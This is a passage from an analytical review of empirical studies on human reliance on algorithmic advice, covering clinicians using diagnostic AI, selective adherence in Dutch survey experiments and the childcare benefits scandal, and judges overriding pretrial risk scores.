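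*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that doctors reject right advice. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors gave answers before and after seeing advice from CORA, a system that answers questions and cites medical texts. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Going by the published counts, CORA was right in 87.5% of the same 736 decisions. The doctors' final answers corrected 31 of CORA's errors but were wrong in 67 cases where CORA was right.

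In 61 of those 67 cases, a doctor started with a wrong answer and did not adopt the right one from CORA, which was 36% of the chances to be corrected. Doctors also gave up 35% of their right answers when CORA was wrong, but this happened only 17 times. They were about equally prone to both mistakes, but rejecting right advice led to more wrong answers because CORA was usually right. Citations affected both mistakes. Doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that a cited text supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support.

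Experts may reject more advice than less experienced clinicians without being better at judging which advice to reject. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), professors of otology rejected 34% of the AI recommendations that differed from their first diagnosis, while senior residents rejected 16%. When they rejected the advice, the professors' final diagnosis was right in 11 of 26 cases and the residents' in 14 of 30.

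### How many errors it takes to do harm

If a share e of the advice is wrong, the average effect on accuracy is

(1 − e) × G − e × L,

which is zero when e = G ÷ (G + L). For example, if right advice adds 10 points and wrong advice costs 30, advice helps when less than a quarter of it is wrong and hurts when more is. With half the advice wrong, as in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors would lose 10 points on average. With 5% wrong, the same doctors would gain 8. A trial with half its advice wrong therefore says nothing directly about the net effect of a system in use, though one can calculate that effect if the trial measures G and L separately.

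Two of the studies above allow this:

| | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Break-even share of errors | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedman and colleagues** | 16 points | 16 points | 50% | 14% |
| **Chanda and colleagues** | 16 points | 18 points | 47% | 12.5% |

These break-even shares are probably too generous, because in both studies the wrong advice came on questions people found hard, where they had fewer right answers to lose.

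To get a better idea of what to expect elsewhere, suppose a doctor follows a fixed share of the advice whether or not it is right, and the advice is wrong no more often in hard cases than in easy ones. Advice then changes her accuracy only when it corrects a mistake or replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so she breaks even when the advice is wrong as often as she is alone. A doctor who is right 64% of the time alone gains from any advice that is wrong less than 36% of the time. One who is right 95% of the time needs advice that is wrong less than 5% of the time, unless she follows right advice more often than wrong advice.

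The calculation also assumes that advice is either right or wrong, which doesn't suit every decision. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care doctors hard cases on which a real AI model did poorly. An expert panel had rated every possible combination of fluids and drugs. Always following the AI would have produced the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. The doctors chose the best treatment 47.1% of the time alone and 56.3% of the time with the AI's recommendation. That gain could be due to chance, but it is no sign of harm. The doctors adopted the exact recommendation about as readily when it was poor as when it was good. But when it was poor, they more often chose a similar option, such as slightly more or less fluid, and these choices were much more likely to be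 the best ones than choices further from the recommendation. A recommendation that is wrong but close may still lead a doctor to the right treatment, perhaps by making her reconsider the case.

In screening, where an AI's errors are rarer than in these experiments, the net effect of its advice can be clearly good. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 with standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI support. Some readers may well have missed cancers because the AI did, but the trial compared whole screening procedures, so it doesn't show how often that happened.

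### Rare errors

The harm done by wrong advice may depend on how rare it is, since people might stop checking if they see few errors and grow suspicious if they see many. None of these trials tested this by varying the share of errors.

Even someone who checks perfectly should catch a smaller share of errors when they are rare, because she needs stronger evidence before she overrides. Take a doctor with a sensitivity (d′) of 2, for whom both kinds of mistake are equally bad and who knows how often the advice is wrong:

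| Share of advice that is wrong | Errors she catches | Errors she misses per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 84% | 79 |
| **5%** | 32% | 34 |
| **1%** | 10% | 9 |

So a low catch rate doesn't by itself show that people have become careless, and better advice still leaves fewer errors in the final decisions. To show carelessness, researchers would have to find that people catch even fewer errors than this. Chen and colleagues' eye-tracking data are weak evidence of such an effect. On the cancers the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often with the AI than without it (0.44 times a second against 0.47).

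The participants in these trials did not know how often the advice was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues' readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and Chanda and colleagues did not mention in their invitations that some answers would be wrong. Participants may therefore have trusted a poor system as if it were a good one, and caught fewer errors than people who knew its record would have.

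Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. Errors that researchers place at random will often fall on cases doctors find easy, while a model's own errors tend to fall on cases doctors also find hard. Before seeing any advice, the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study were right in 73% of the decisions where CORA was right, but in only 52% of those where it was wrong.

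## Officials who follow advice that fits what they already believe

Officials who decide on benefits, bail or teachers' contracts often have an opinion about the person before they see an algorithm's advice. Following the advice more readily when it matches that opinion is called selective adherence. Officials who do this will miss errors that look plausible to them and override correct advice about people who defy their expectations, so even an unprejudiced algorithm might do little to make their decisions fairer.

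### Three experiments on teachers' contracts

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this in three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played school board members who had to choose which of three teachers on trial contracts to let go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a 1-to-10 score predicting her future performance. Some participants, chosen at random, read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the others read that human consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate.

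The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the evaluation. The scenario comes from the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithm's score despite a good reputation.

The first experiment, in February 2020, had 605 participants from the general public, whose members can serve on Dutch school boards. When the scores came from an algorithm, 11.5% of participants let go the teacher with the lowest score, compared with 11.9% when the scores came from consultants. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, the rates were 10.8% with the algorithm and 9.5% with consultants. Pooled across both experiments, they were 11.1% and 10.5%. Given the margin of error, the true rate with the algorithm could be anywhere from about two percentage points lower than with consultants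 to about four points higher.

Participants therefore didn't defer much more to an algorithm than to a human expert, which is the comparison Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use to test for automation bias. They could still have given too much weight to scores from both sources, but that seems unlikely because about 80% of them went by the written evaluation instead. If the scores were 95% accurate, participants may have relied on them too little. Nobody can check this, because the teachers were invented and have no future performance to compare with the scores.

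In the second experiment, the researchers also gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% let her go when she had the Dutch name and 12.3% when she had the Moroccan one. The odds of letting her go were 1.5 times as high with the Moroccan name (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 2.40). The difference is statistically significant on the one-sided test that suits a prediction registered in advance (p = 0.042), but not on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083).

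The third experiment repeated the second with civil servants. The table shows how many participants of Dutch descent let go the lowest-scoring teacher in each:

| Source of the score | Dutch name | Moroccan-Dutch name |
|---|---|---|
| **Public, algorithm** | 10.6% of 216 | 11.6% of 189 |
| **Public, consultants** | 6.2% of 193 | 12.9% of 194 |
| **Civil servants, algorithm** | 5.9% of 303 | 2.7% of 292 |
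| **Civil servants, consultants** | 10.7% of 300 | 7.1% of 308 |

Almost all of the effect among the public comes from the consultants' scores. With the algorithm's scores, about 23 people let the teacher with the Dutch name go and 22 the teacher with the Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people adhere selectively to both kinds of advice, because chance could explain the difference between the results for consultants and algorithms (p = 0.147). That is a fair reason to doubt that algorithms make the bias worse. But on its own, the experiment is hardly any evidence that people follow algorithms selectively, although other researchers often cite it for that.

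The design also can't separate selective adherence from ordinary discrimination. Only the teacher with the lowest score ever had the Moroccan name. Participants who were reluctant to keep a Moroccan-Dutch teacher would let her go more often even if they ignored her score. To rule this out, the researchers would also have to give the same name to a teacher with a high score.

### The childcare benefits scandal

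The civil servants took part in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over its handling of childcare benefits. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to flag applicants for closer checks, and nationality was one of the criteria. Officials then reviewed the flagged cases by hand and wrongly accused families of fraud. Many of the families were of Moroccan, Turkish or Dutch Antillean origin. Officials demanded repayments that could reach tens of thousands of euros, and some families went bankrupt or broke up. A parliamentary report in December 2020 called the families' treatment an "unprecedented injustice", and the Dutch data protection authority found that both the algorithm's selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory.

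Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the scandal as a real-world example of the pattern in their second experiment. The scandal does show that human review failed to stop a discriminatory algorithm. But officials would have treated minority families worse even if they had accepted flags equally readily for all families, because the algorithm flagged more minority families. To show selective adherence, researchers would need to know how often officials dismissed flags for families of different origins.

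In the experiment, the civil servants were less likely to let the teacher go when she had the Moroccan name (5.0%) than when she had the Dutch one (8.3%). This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.020) and in the opposite direction from selective adherence, though it is often described as a failure to find selective adherence. The civil servants were also less likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm (4.8%) than when it came from consultants (8.6%).

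Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. A third of the participants mentioned it when asked for an example of an algorithm in government. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants. That difference could easily be chance, which fits their explanation for the distrust of algorithms. Splitting the sample the same way to compare the two names would test more directly whether the scandal had also changed how civil servants treated the Moroccan-Dutch teacher.

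Another possible explanation is that civil servants are less prejudiced than the public, perhaps because of their training. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt this because other studies have found that officials discriminate. This explanation also fits the result poorly, since a lack of prejudice should remove the difference between the names, not reverse it.

Participants may instead have given the answers they thought they should give. A survey panel with links to the government had invited them, at a time when discrimination by civil servants was in the news. Many could probably guess why one teacher had a Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recognise this possibility but consider a sincere change of attitude more plausible. Either explanation would lead to the same answers in an anonymous survey, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

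Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole difference between the public and the civil servants. The effect among the public was weak, and averaging it with the result for civil servants gives roughly zero. But a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that two studies of the same underlying effect would differ this much only about 0.4% of the time. The civil servants were also older and better educated, and all of them saw a version in which the lowest-scoring teacher had the best evaluation, but none of these factors clearly changed the effect in the second experiment.

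There was no survey of civil servants from before the scandal to compare with. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a replication in which randomly chosen participants are told in advance that they will be held accountable for their decisions. If this reduces selective adherence, it would be more plausible that public scrutiny after the scandal did the same.

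### Police officers, lawyers and social workers

Selective adherence can also mean following advice that matches professional judgment, which is more likely to be right than an ethnic stereotype. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three invented crimes: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case, an imaginary AI predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended one of two places to wait for them. The researchers had interviewed other officers to find out which place most officers would consider sensible. For the cash machine robbery, it was the one near the motorway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. The AI recommended the sensible place or the other one at random, with or without a short explanation.

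The officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Fits professional judgment** | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| **Contradicts it** | 4.73 | 4.98 |

On average, officers' trust was about 0.38 points lower when the recommendation contradicted their professional judgment, but it was still above the midpoint of the scale. Selten and colleagues' conclusion that officers trust only advice that confirms what they think is therefore too strong. The explanations had no statistically significant effect on trust, but the margin of error includes effects as large as 0.40 points, slightly more than the estimated effect of agreement.

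The evidence on what officers did is more indirect. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of following the AI. If agreement affects following only through trust, an extra 0.38 points of trust would raise the odds by just 10%. Officers could also choose the sensible place without help, so a high rate of following advice they agreed with wouldn't show that the advice had influenced them. The experiment included a group that saw no recommendation, which could have settled this, but Selten and colleagues left that group out because it did not fit their registered hypotheses.

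Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, recorded people's opinions before showing them any advice. They recruited 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or the law, including lawyers, paralegals and a few judges. In the first of three experiments, participants estimated how likely a defendant was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The second estimate was attributed at random to an algorithm, an experienced judge, or a survey of people like themselves, but the number was the same whatever the source.

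In 79% of cases, participants gave the advice less than half the weight. They gave about 6 percentage points more weight to the algorithm than to the judge, and 12 points more to the judge than to the survey. The algorithm and the judge did not clearly differ on another measure, how far the final estimate was from the advice. In the other two experiments, participants deciding on warrants relied more on a facial recognition algorithm than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. Participants relied on a sentencing algorithm about as much as on a judge, but less than on prosecutors or an experienced probation officer.

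These results seem to conflict with those from the Dutch school boards, but participants read different descriptions of the advice. Kennedy and colleagues' participants read that the algorithm drew on thousands of past cases, which is a good reason to weigh it more heavily than one judge's opinion. The Dutch participants read that the algorithm and the consultants were equally accurate. Kennedy and colleagues also found that people's attitudes predicted their behaviour poorly. One participant called algorithms unreliable for predicting human behaviour and then adopted the algorithm's estimates completely.

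Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and explicitly mentions automation bias, which overseers are supposed to stay aware of. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines that mention. Under a July 2026 amendment, the duty applies from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

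Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 children's services practitioners in Britain and the United States about three risk tools. Nine described combining a tool with their own judgment, five largely ignored it, and one deferred to it in one scenario, with some people in more than one group. Some were comfortable with a tool because it usually confirmed their assessment. Another had doubts because a tool gave one family a high score that "just really didn't make sense". Snow regards both reactions as confirmation bias.

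A sensible practitioner might react the same way, though. In one of Snow's scenarios, a tool rates a boy as low risk, but the week before, staff had closed an almost identical case and the child turned out to be suffering abuse. Several practitioners said they would be more cautious this time. Snow attributes this to the vivid memory of the earlier case, partly because some described feeling worried, but accepts that they may have been updating their beliefs rationally. One missed case is some evidence that a tool underestimates the risk for similar children. How much it should count depends on how many similar cases the tool got right, and the scenario didn't include that information.

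### Experiments with real outcomes

Before the study of defendants and borrowers described earlier, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 online workers in *Disparate Interactions* to estimate the risk that real defendants would be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. Each worker saw profiles of 25 defendants, which included race and gender. Some also saw the estimate of a risk tool that used neither. Green and Chen measured the tool's influence on the estimates for each defendant with a version of the weight of advice. In place of one person's first and final estimates, they used the average estimate of workers without the tool and the average estimate of workers with it.

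When the tool suggested a higher risk than workers would have estimated alone, it influenced them 25.9% more if the defendant was black than if the defendant was white. Workers were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a higher risk than the tool did when the defendant was black. This is better evidence of selective adherence than the Dutch experiments, because the comparison with workers who saw no tool accounts for the estimates people would have made anyway.

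Workers seem to have been mistaken in treating the same estimate differently for black and white defendants. Green and Chen report that the tool was well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of defendants with a 30% estimate did violate the terms of their release. If this was equally true of both groups, the same estimate meant the same risk, and workers had no good reason to treat it differently. They may not have known this, and some may have treated the groups differently because they falsely believed that a tool without information on race would underestimate the risk for black defendants.

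The participants were not judges, however. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that still few studies of hiring compare the fairness of decisions made by people, by AI, and by the two together. In one exception, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 people add up numbers and play a game in which they could repay money lent to them. The professionals then chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring them or lending to them, and earned money according to how well one of their choices had done.

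The professionals first said which characteristics they preferred in a candidate. A third of them then chose without AI. Another third saw ratings from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The researchers told those who saw ratings which kind of AI they had and that relying on the generic one could lead to discrimination.

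The professionals followed the fair and generic AIs equally, but not often. Even when the AI rated one candidate two grades above the other, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair AI, but with the generic AI they favoured men and became less likely to choose Italians. Knowing that an AI might discriminate therefore didn't stop it from influencing them. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions as well as the individual choices.

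Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic AI more often when it shared those preferences. But their preferences affected their choices just as much without any AI, which makes it doubtful that they followed the advice selectively. For example, a manager might choose candidate A over candidate B 60% of the time without advice. If a recommendation for either candidate adds 5 points to that candidate's chances, she will follow a recommendation of A 65% of the time and a recommendation of B only 45% of the time. This 20-point gap comes entirely from her existing preference, because both recommendations affect her choice equally. A study that only compares how often people follow agreeable and disagreeable advice will therefore be misleading.

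### When agreeable advice deserves more trust

Even if people do give more weight to advice that fits what they believe, they may be right to. If a belief is well founded, advice that contradicts it is more likely to be wrong than advice that supports it. An experienced officer who rejects a strange recommendation may be using the very knowledge that justified having a person decide.

Suppose an algorithm is right in 80% of yes/no cases and its errors are unrelated to those of the person it advises. The chance that its advice is right then depends on whether she agrees with it and on how good her own judgment is:

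| Her accuracy alone | Advice right when she agrees | Advice right when she disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 86% | 73% |
| **80%** | 94% | 50% |
| **90%** | 97% | 31% |

All three people should have more confidence in advice they agree with. The 90%-accurate person should also reject all advice that contradicts her, unless something about the case suggests that she is wrong. The 60%-accurate person should accept advice that contradicts her, even though it is less reliable than advice she agrees with. If she rejects it, she is making a mistake, but an observer would see her behave the same way as the 90%-accurate person. When a person and the algorithm share evidence, their agreement deserves less confidence than the table suggests, because the person would be counting the same evidence twice.

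Disagreement can also be evidence that an algorithm is unreliable. Say an officer is 90% sure of an escape route and thinks a new tool is equally likely to be good (90% accurate) or useless (50%, no better than a coin toss). If the tool agrees with her, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 62%. If it disagrees, the chance falls to 26%. The officers in Selten and colleagues' study had no track record by which to judge the AI, so it was reasonable for them to trust its odd recommendations less. It is impossible to say whether a drop of 0.38 points was too large without knowing how good their judgment was.

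The same defence is much weaker in the case of the teacher with the Moroccan name. Participants already had an evaluation of her and a score they believed was 95% accurate. Her surname could make the low score more credible only if it provided information about her teaching that the evaluation and the score did not, and nothing in the experiment gave participants a reason to think it did. Even if ethnicity did predict performance, whether a school board should use it would be a separate question.

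To tell bias from sensible use of advice, researchers need to know the right answers and what people would have decided without the advice. They can then check whether people reject disagreeable advice more often than its accuracy justifies. It also helps to measure people's beliefs beforehand, since otherwise the researchers have to guess which advice participants will find agreeable. The experiments compare as follows:

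| | Right answers used | Participants' own views measured first | Group without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alon-Barkat and Busuioc** | no | no | no |
| **Selten and colleagues** | no | no | yes, but not analysed |
| **Kennedy and colleagues, first experiment** | no | yes | no |
| **Green and Chen** | yes | no | yes |
| **Gaudeul and colleagues** | yes | yes | yes |

Gaudeul and colleagues' study comes closest to what is needed, and it doesn't support the idea that people use AI mainly to back up their preferences. Their preferences did cost them money, because the AI's ratings of the candidates were more accurate than their own. The AI may have been unusually accurate, since it had learned from the same 528 people it was rating. Green and Chen's study is the best evidence of the harmful kind of selective adherence, in which people respond differently to equally informative estimates because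 of a defendant's race.

A stronger test would change only the advice about a case. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, tests whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant. The comparison doesn't require knowing whether the algorithm or the expert is right. If the experts also gave their opinion of each applicant before seeing the score, researchers could compare how much they were influenced by scores that supported their opinion and by equally informative scores that contradicted it.

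### What hypothetical cases leave out

Random assignment makes it likely that changing the advice or the name caused the differences in people's answers, but the size of those differences may mean little outside the survey. In the school board experiments, only about one in ten members of the public followed the score, partly because the researchers had paired it with a conflicting written evaluation. If the evaluation had been vaguer, many more people might have followed the score, and the effect of the name might have changed too.

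In a short scenario, people also can't look for more information. A real school board could watch the teacher in class or ask why the score was so low, and a prejudiced board might investigate some teachers more thoroughly than others. Survey participants get the same few facts about every teacher, so the experiment can't detect this kind of bias. Participants also have no time to learn how reliable the algorithm is, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials may defer to algorithms more after using good ones for a while.

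Organisations also influence how free officials are to disagree. Selten and colleagues cite a comparison of similar predictive policing systems, in which Dutch officers treated theirs as a "helping hand" while German officers found it harder to depart from the recommendations. In interviews after Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

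## Court records of judges overriding risk scores

Court records show how judges responded to an algorithm's advice when someone's liberty depended on the decision. But for many of these decisions, nobody ever learns whether the judge was right.

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and on what conditions. A common condition is money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. Bail exists to protect the public and to get defendants to court, so the judge is largely making a prediction. Many courts give the judge a score for the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested again.

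*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the score that Kentucky introduced in March 2011, a checklist of 12 yes/no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, a past conviction for felony escape added 3, and past misdemeanor convictions added 2. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Someone with a pending case, past misdemeanors and a history of drug abuse had 11 points, or moderate risk. Judges heard only the category, not the total. A score like this only ranks people by risk. Choosing the point at which the court recommends bail or detention is a policy decision.

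### Mistakes that leave no trace

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or get arrested again. Nobody knows what the 20 in jail would have done if released. If the algorithm recommended releasing 15 of those 20, the judge's 15 overrides could all be right or all be wrong. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes they can see.

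Judges, too, see only some of their mistakes. As McKay points out, a judge's mistake is visible only when she releases someone who then misbehaves, so a judge who jails too many harmless people gets no evidence of it.

The missing outcomes can greatly affect the results. In the study described next, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume that all or none of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved if released.

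### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw a recommendation and separate scores for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of these defendants and detained 12% of those the algorithm would have released. Detention here includes setting bail that the defendant did not pay.

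A judge may agree with the algorithm about who is most dangerous but override it because she thinks the court should jail fewer people. To exclude such preferences, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If the defendants she released misbehaved more than that, she was worse than the algorithm at choosing whom to release.

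The difficulty is that judges jailed some of those low-scoring defendants. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes in four steps:

1. They took all defendants below a given score. Cases go to whichever judge is on shift, so judges working similar shifts see similar defendants.
2. For each judge, they calculated the share of this group she released and the misconduct rate among the people she released. Some judges released nearly everyone, so their figures come close to showing what the whole group would have done.
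3. They drew a line through the judges' figures and extended it to a release rate of 100%.
4. They repeated this for other scores, then compared each judge with the algorithm, allowing for chance error in her figures.

For example, they estimated that 13.8% of the people the algorithm would have released would have misbehaved if freed, compared with 14.7% of all defendants.

The method assumes that judges' caseloads are comparable, that the line continues in the same direction beyond the data, and that judges are trying to prevent misconduct. Defendants' recorded characteristics were similar across judges, which supports the first assumption. To test the second, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst outcomes beyond that. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

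In the main analysis, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rates. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release.

The comparison with random choice is much less certain, with a margin of error from about 42% to 97% of judges. It also implies, surprisingly, that judges jailed people who were safer than the ones they released, even though the jailed defendants had higher risk scores on average. Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% misbehaved, so an overall rate of 14.7% would mean that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved if released. This may be true, but at the top of the margin of error for the 14.7%, the figure for the jailed defendants would be about 20%.

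Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would reduce the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. But more defendants would misbehave overall, about 15 per 100 instead of 13, because more would be free.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, though the margin of error on this figure includes zero. A different statistical method gave an estimate of 8%. The evidence is stronger that some judges are consistently more skilled than others. Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance. The bail score was also simple, and an estimated 95% of judges did worse than a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

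### What the better judges did differently

The data were too noisy to identify the best judges individually, so Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. Their "high-skill" group contains every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it may well include some who did worse. They also used the same results to sort the judges and to compare the groups, which tends to exaggerate the difference between them.

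Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on the algorithm's own inputs.

The researchers then trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. If the judges had decided as predicted, both groups would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. In reality, the high-skill judges did better than predicted and the others did worse. The difference therefore probably came from how the two groups used contextual information, such as details of the charge or signs of mental illness. The high-skill judges seem to have learned something from it, while it mostly added noise to the others' decisions.

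The lower-skill judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, though Angelova and colleagues say these factors hardly predict misconduct. These judges were more likely to release people with aggravating factors that do predict it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls this evidence suggestive because there were only 62 judges.

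Recent cases also influenced some judges. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the judges' next four shifts, their release rates for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points, with no clear change in misconduct among those released. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and close to zero for white defendants. Lower-skill judges accounted for the drop, while high-skill judges showed no clear reaction.

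Part of the high-skill judges' advantage may come from the conditions they imposed. They set money bail less often and were more likely to require supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If these conditions prevent misconduct, a judge could get better results than the algorithm without being better at predicting who is dangerous.

Judges who had been police officers were less likely to be in the better group, and no other personal characteristic the researchers checked was clearly related to skill. The police finding could easily be chance, because the researchers tested several characteristics on so few judges.

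### Different aims or poor predictions?

A judge who seems to predict badly may be pursuing an aim that the score leaves out. In Virginia, for example, judges sentencing young offenders were lenient despite high risk scores, according to a summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*. It would be a mistake to count those overrides as errors, because sentencing judges may legitimately consider more than risk, and many people think youth is a reason for mercy.

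Bail is a better place to test prediction because, in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still have other aims, so the researchers tested several.

Most judges also did worse than the algorithm when the researchers counted only violent arrests, and 91% did worse when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This suggests that judges didn't do worse simply because they care mostly about violence and tolerate missed court dates.

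About a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and these tended to be the more accurate judges. So accepting more misconduct in return for treating racial groups more equally can't explain why the others did badly.

The researchers repeated the comparison within groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge. In each group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Any leniency toward some kinds of people, such as the young, would therefore not fully explain the judges' results. If it did, they should do as well as the algorithm when choosing among young defendants or among older ones.

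These tests make poor prediction the more likely explanation for most of the gap. They can't rule out that judges had other aims that depend on facts missing from the records. For example, a judge might release a riskier defendant because the defendant is a child's only caregiver. The law in this city doesn't allow release for that reason, but some people would consider it a good decision.

Judges may also release fewer people after a violent case to protect themselves. A judge who expects more public scrutiny might become stricter without changing her mind about anyone's risk, and this would also look like an overreaction.

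### Recommendations and blame

A change in Kentucky law let researchers study how recommendations affect judges when the predictions stay the same. Before June 2011, judges could hear a defendant's risk category. The new law added a recommendation not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. About 90% of cases fell into these two categories, but before the law, judges had released defendants without money bail in only 32% of cases.

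In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used about 131,000 cases to compare changes in bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with changes for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and by about 40% for those just below the high-risk cut-off.

The law also required judges to consider the risk category, which had been optional before, so part of the rise could come from judges learning about risk. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the categories in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the remaining cases, the effect of the recommendation alone was 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges could already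 tell that these defendants were low risk, so learning about risk probably doesn't explain that increase.

Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the legislature recommended release. The data fit this explanation, but would also fit judges simply doing what the legislature wanted. In either case, judges changed their decisions without getting a better prediction.

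McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model the reverse case, in which a mistake costs a judge more if she made it against advice. Let J be the cost of jailing someone harmless and R the cost of releasing someone who misbehaves. If the algorithm recommends detention, let D be the extra personal cost to the judge of releasing someone who then misbehaves. She will release the defendant only if she thinks the chance of misconduct is no higher than

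J ÷ (J + R + D).

Suppose J and R are equal. Without the extra cost D, a judge releases anyone whose risk is 50% or lower. If D is as large as J, her limit falls to 33%. If she then considers everything, including the algorithm's advice, and puts a defendant's risk at 40%, she will jail someone she believes the court should release.

The judge hasn't given the algorithm's evidence too much weight, though her decision would look like automation bias. So teaching her about the algorithm's accuracy would do little good. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm recommend detention less often, or give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Withholding advice gives the judge less information, but it frees her to act on what she knows.

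There is some evidence that judges respond to electoral pressure. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote. Release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

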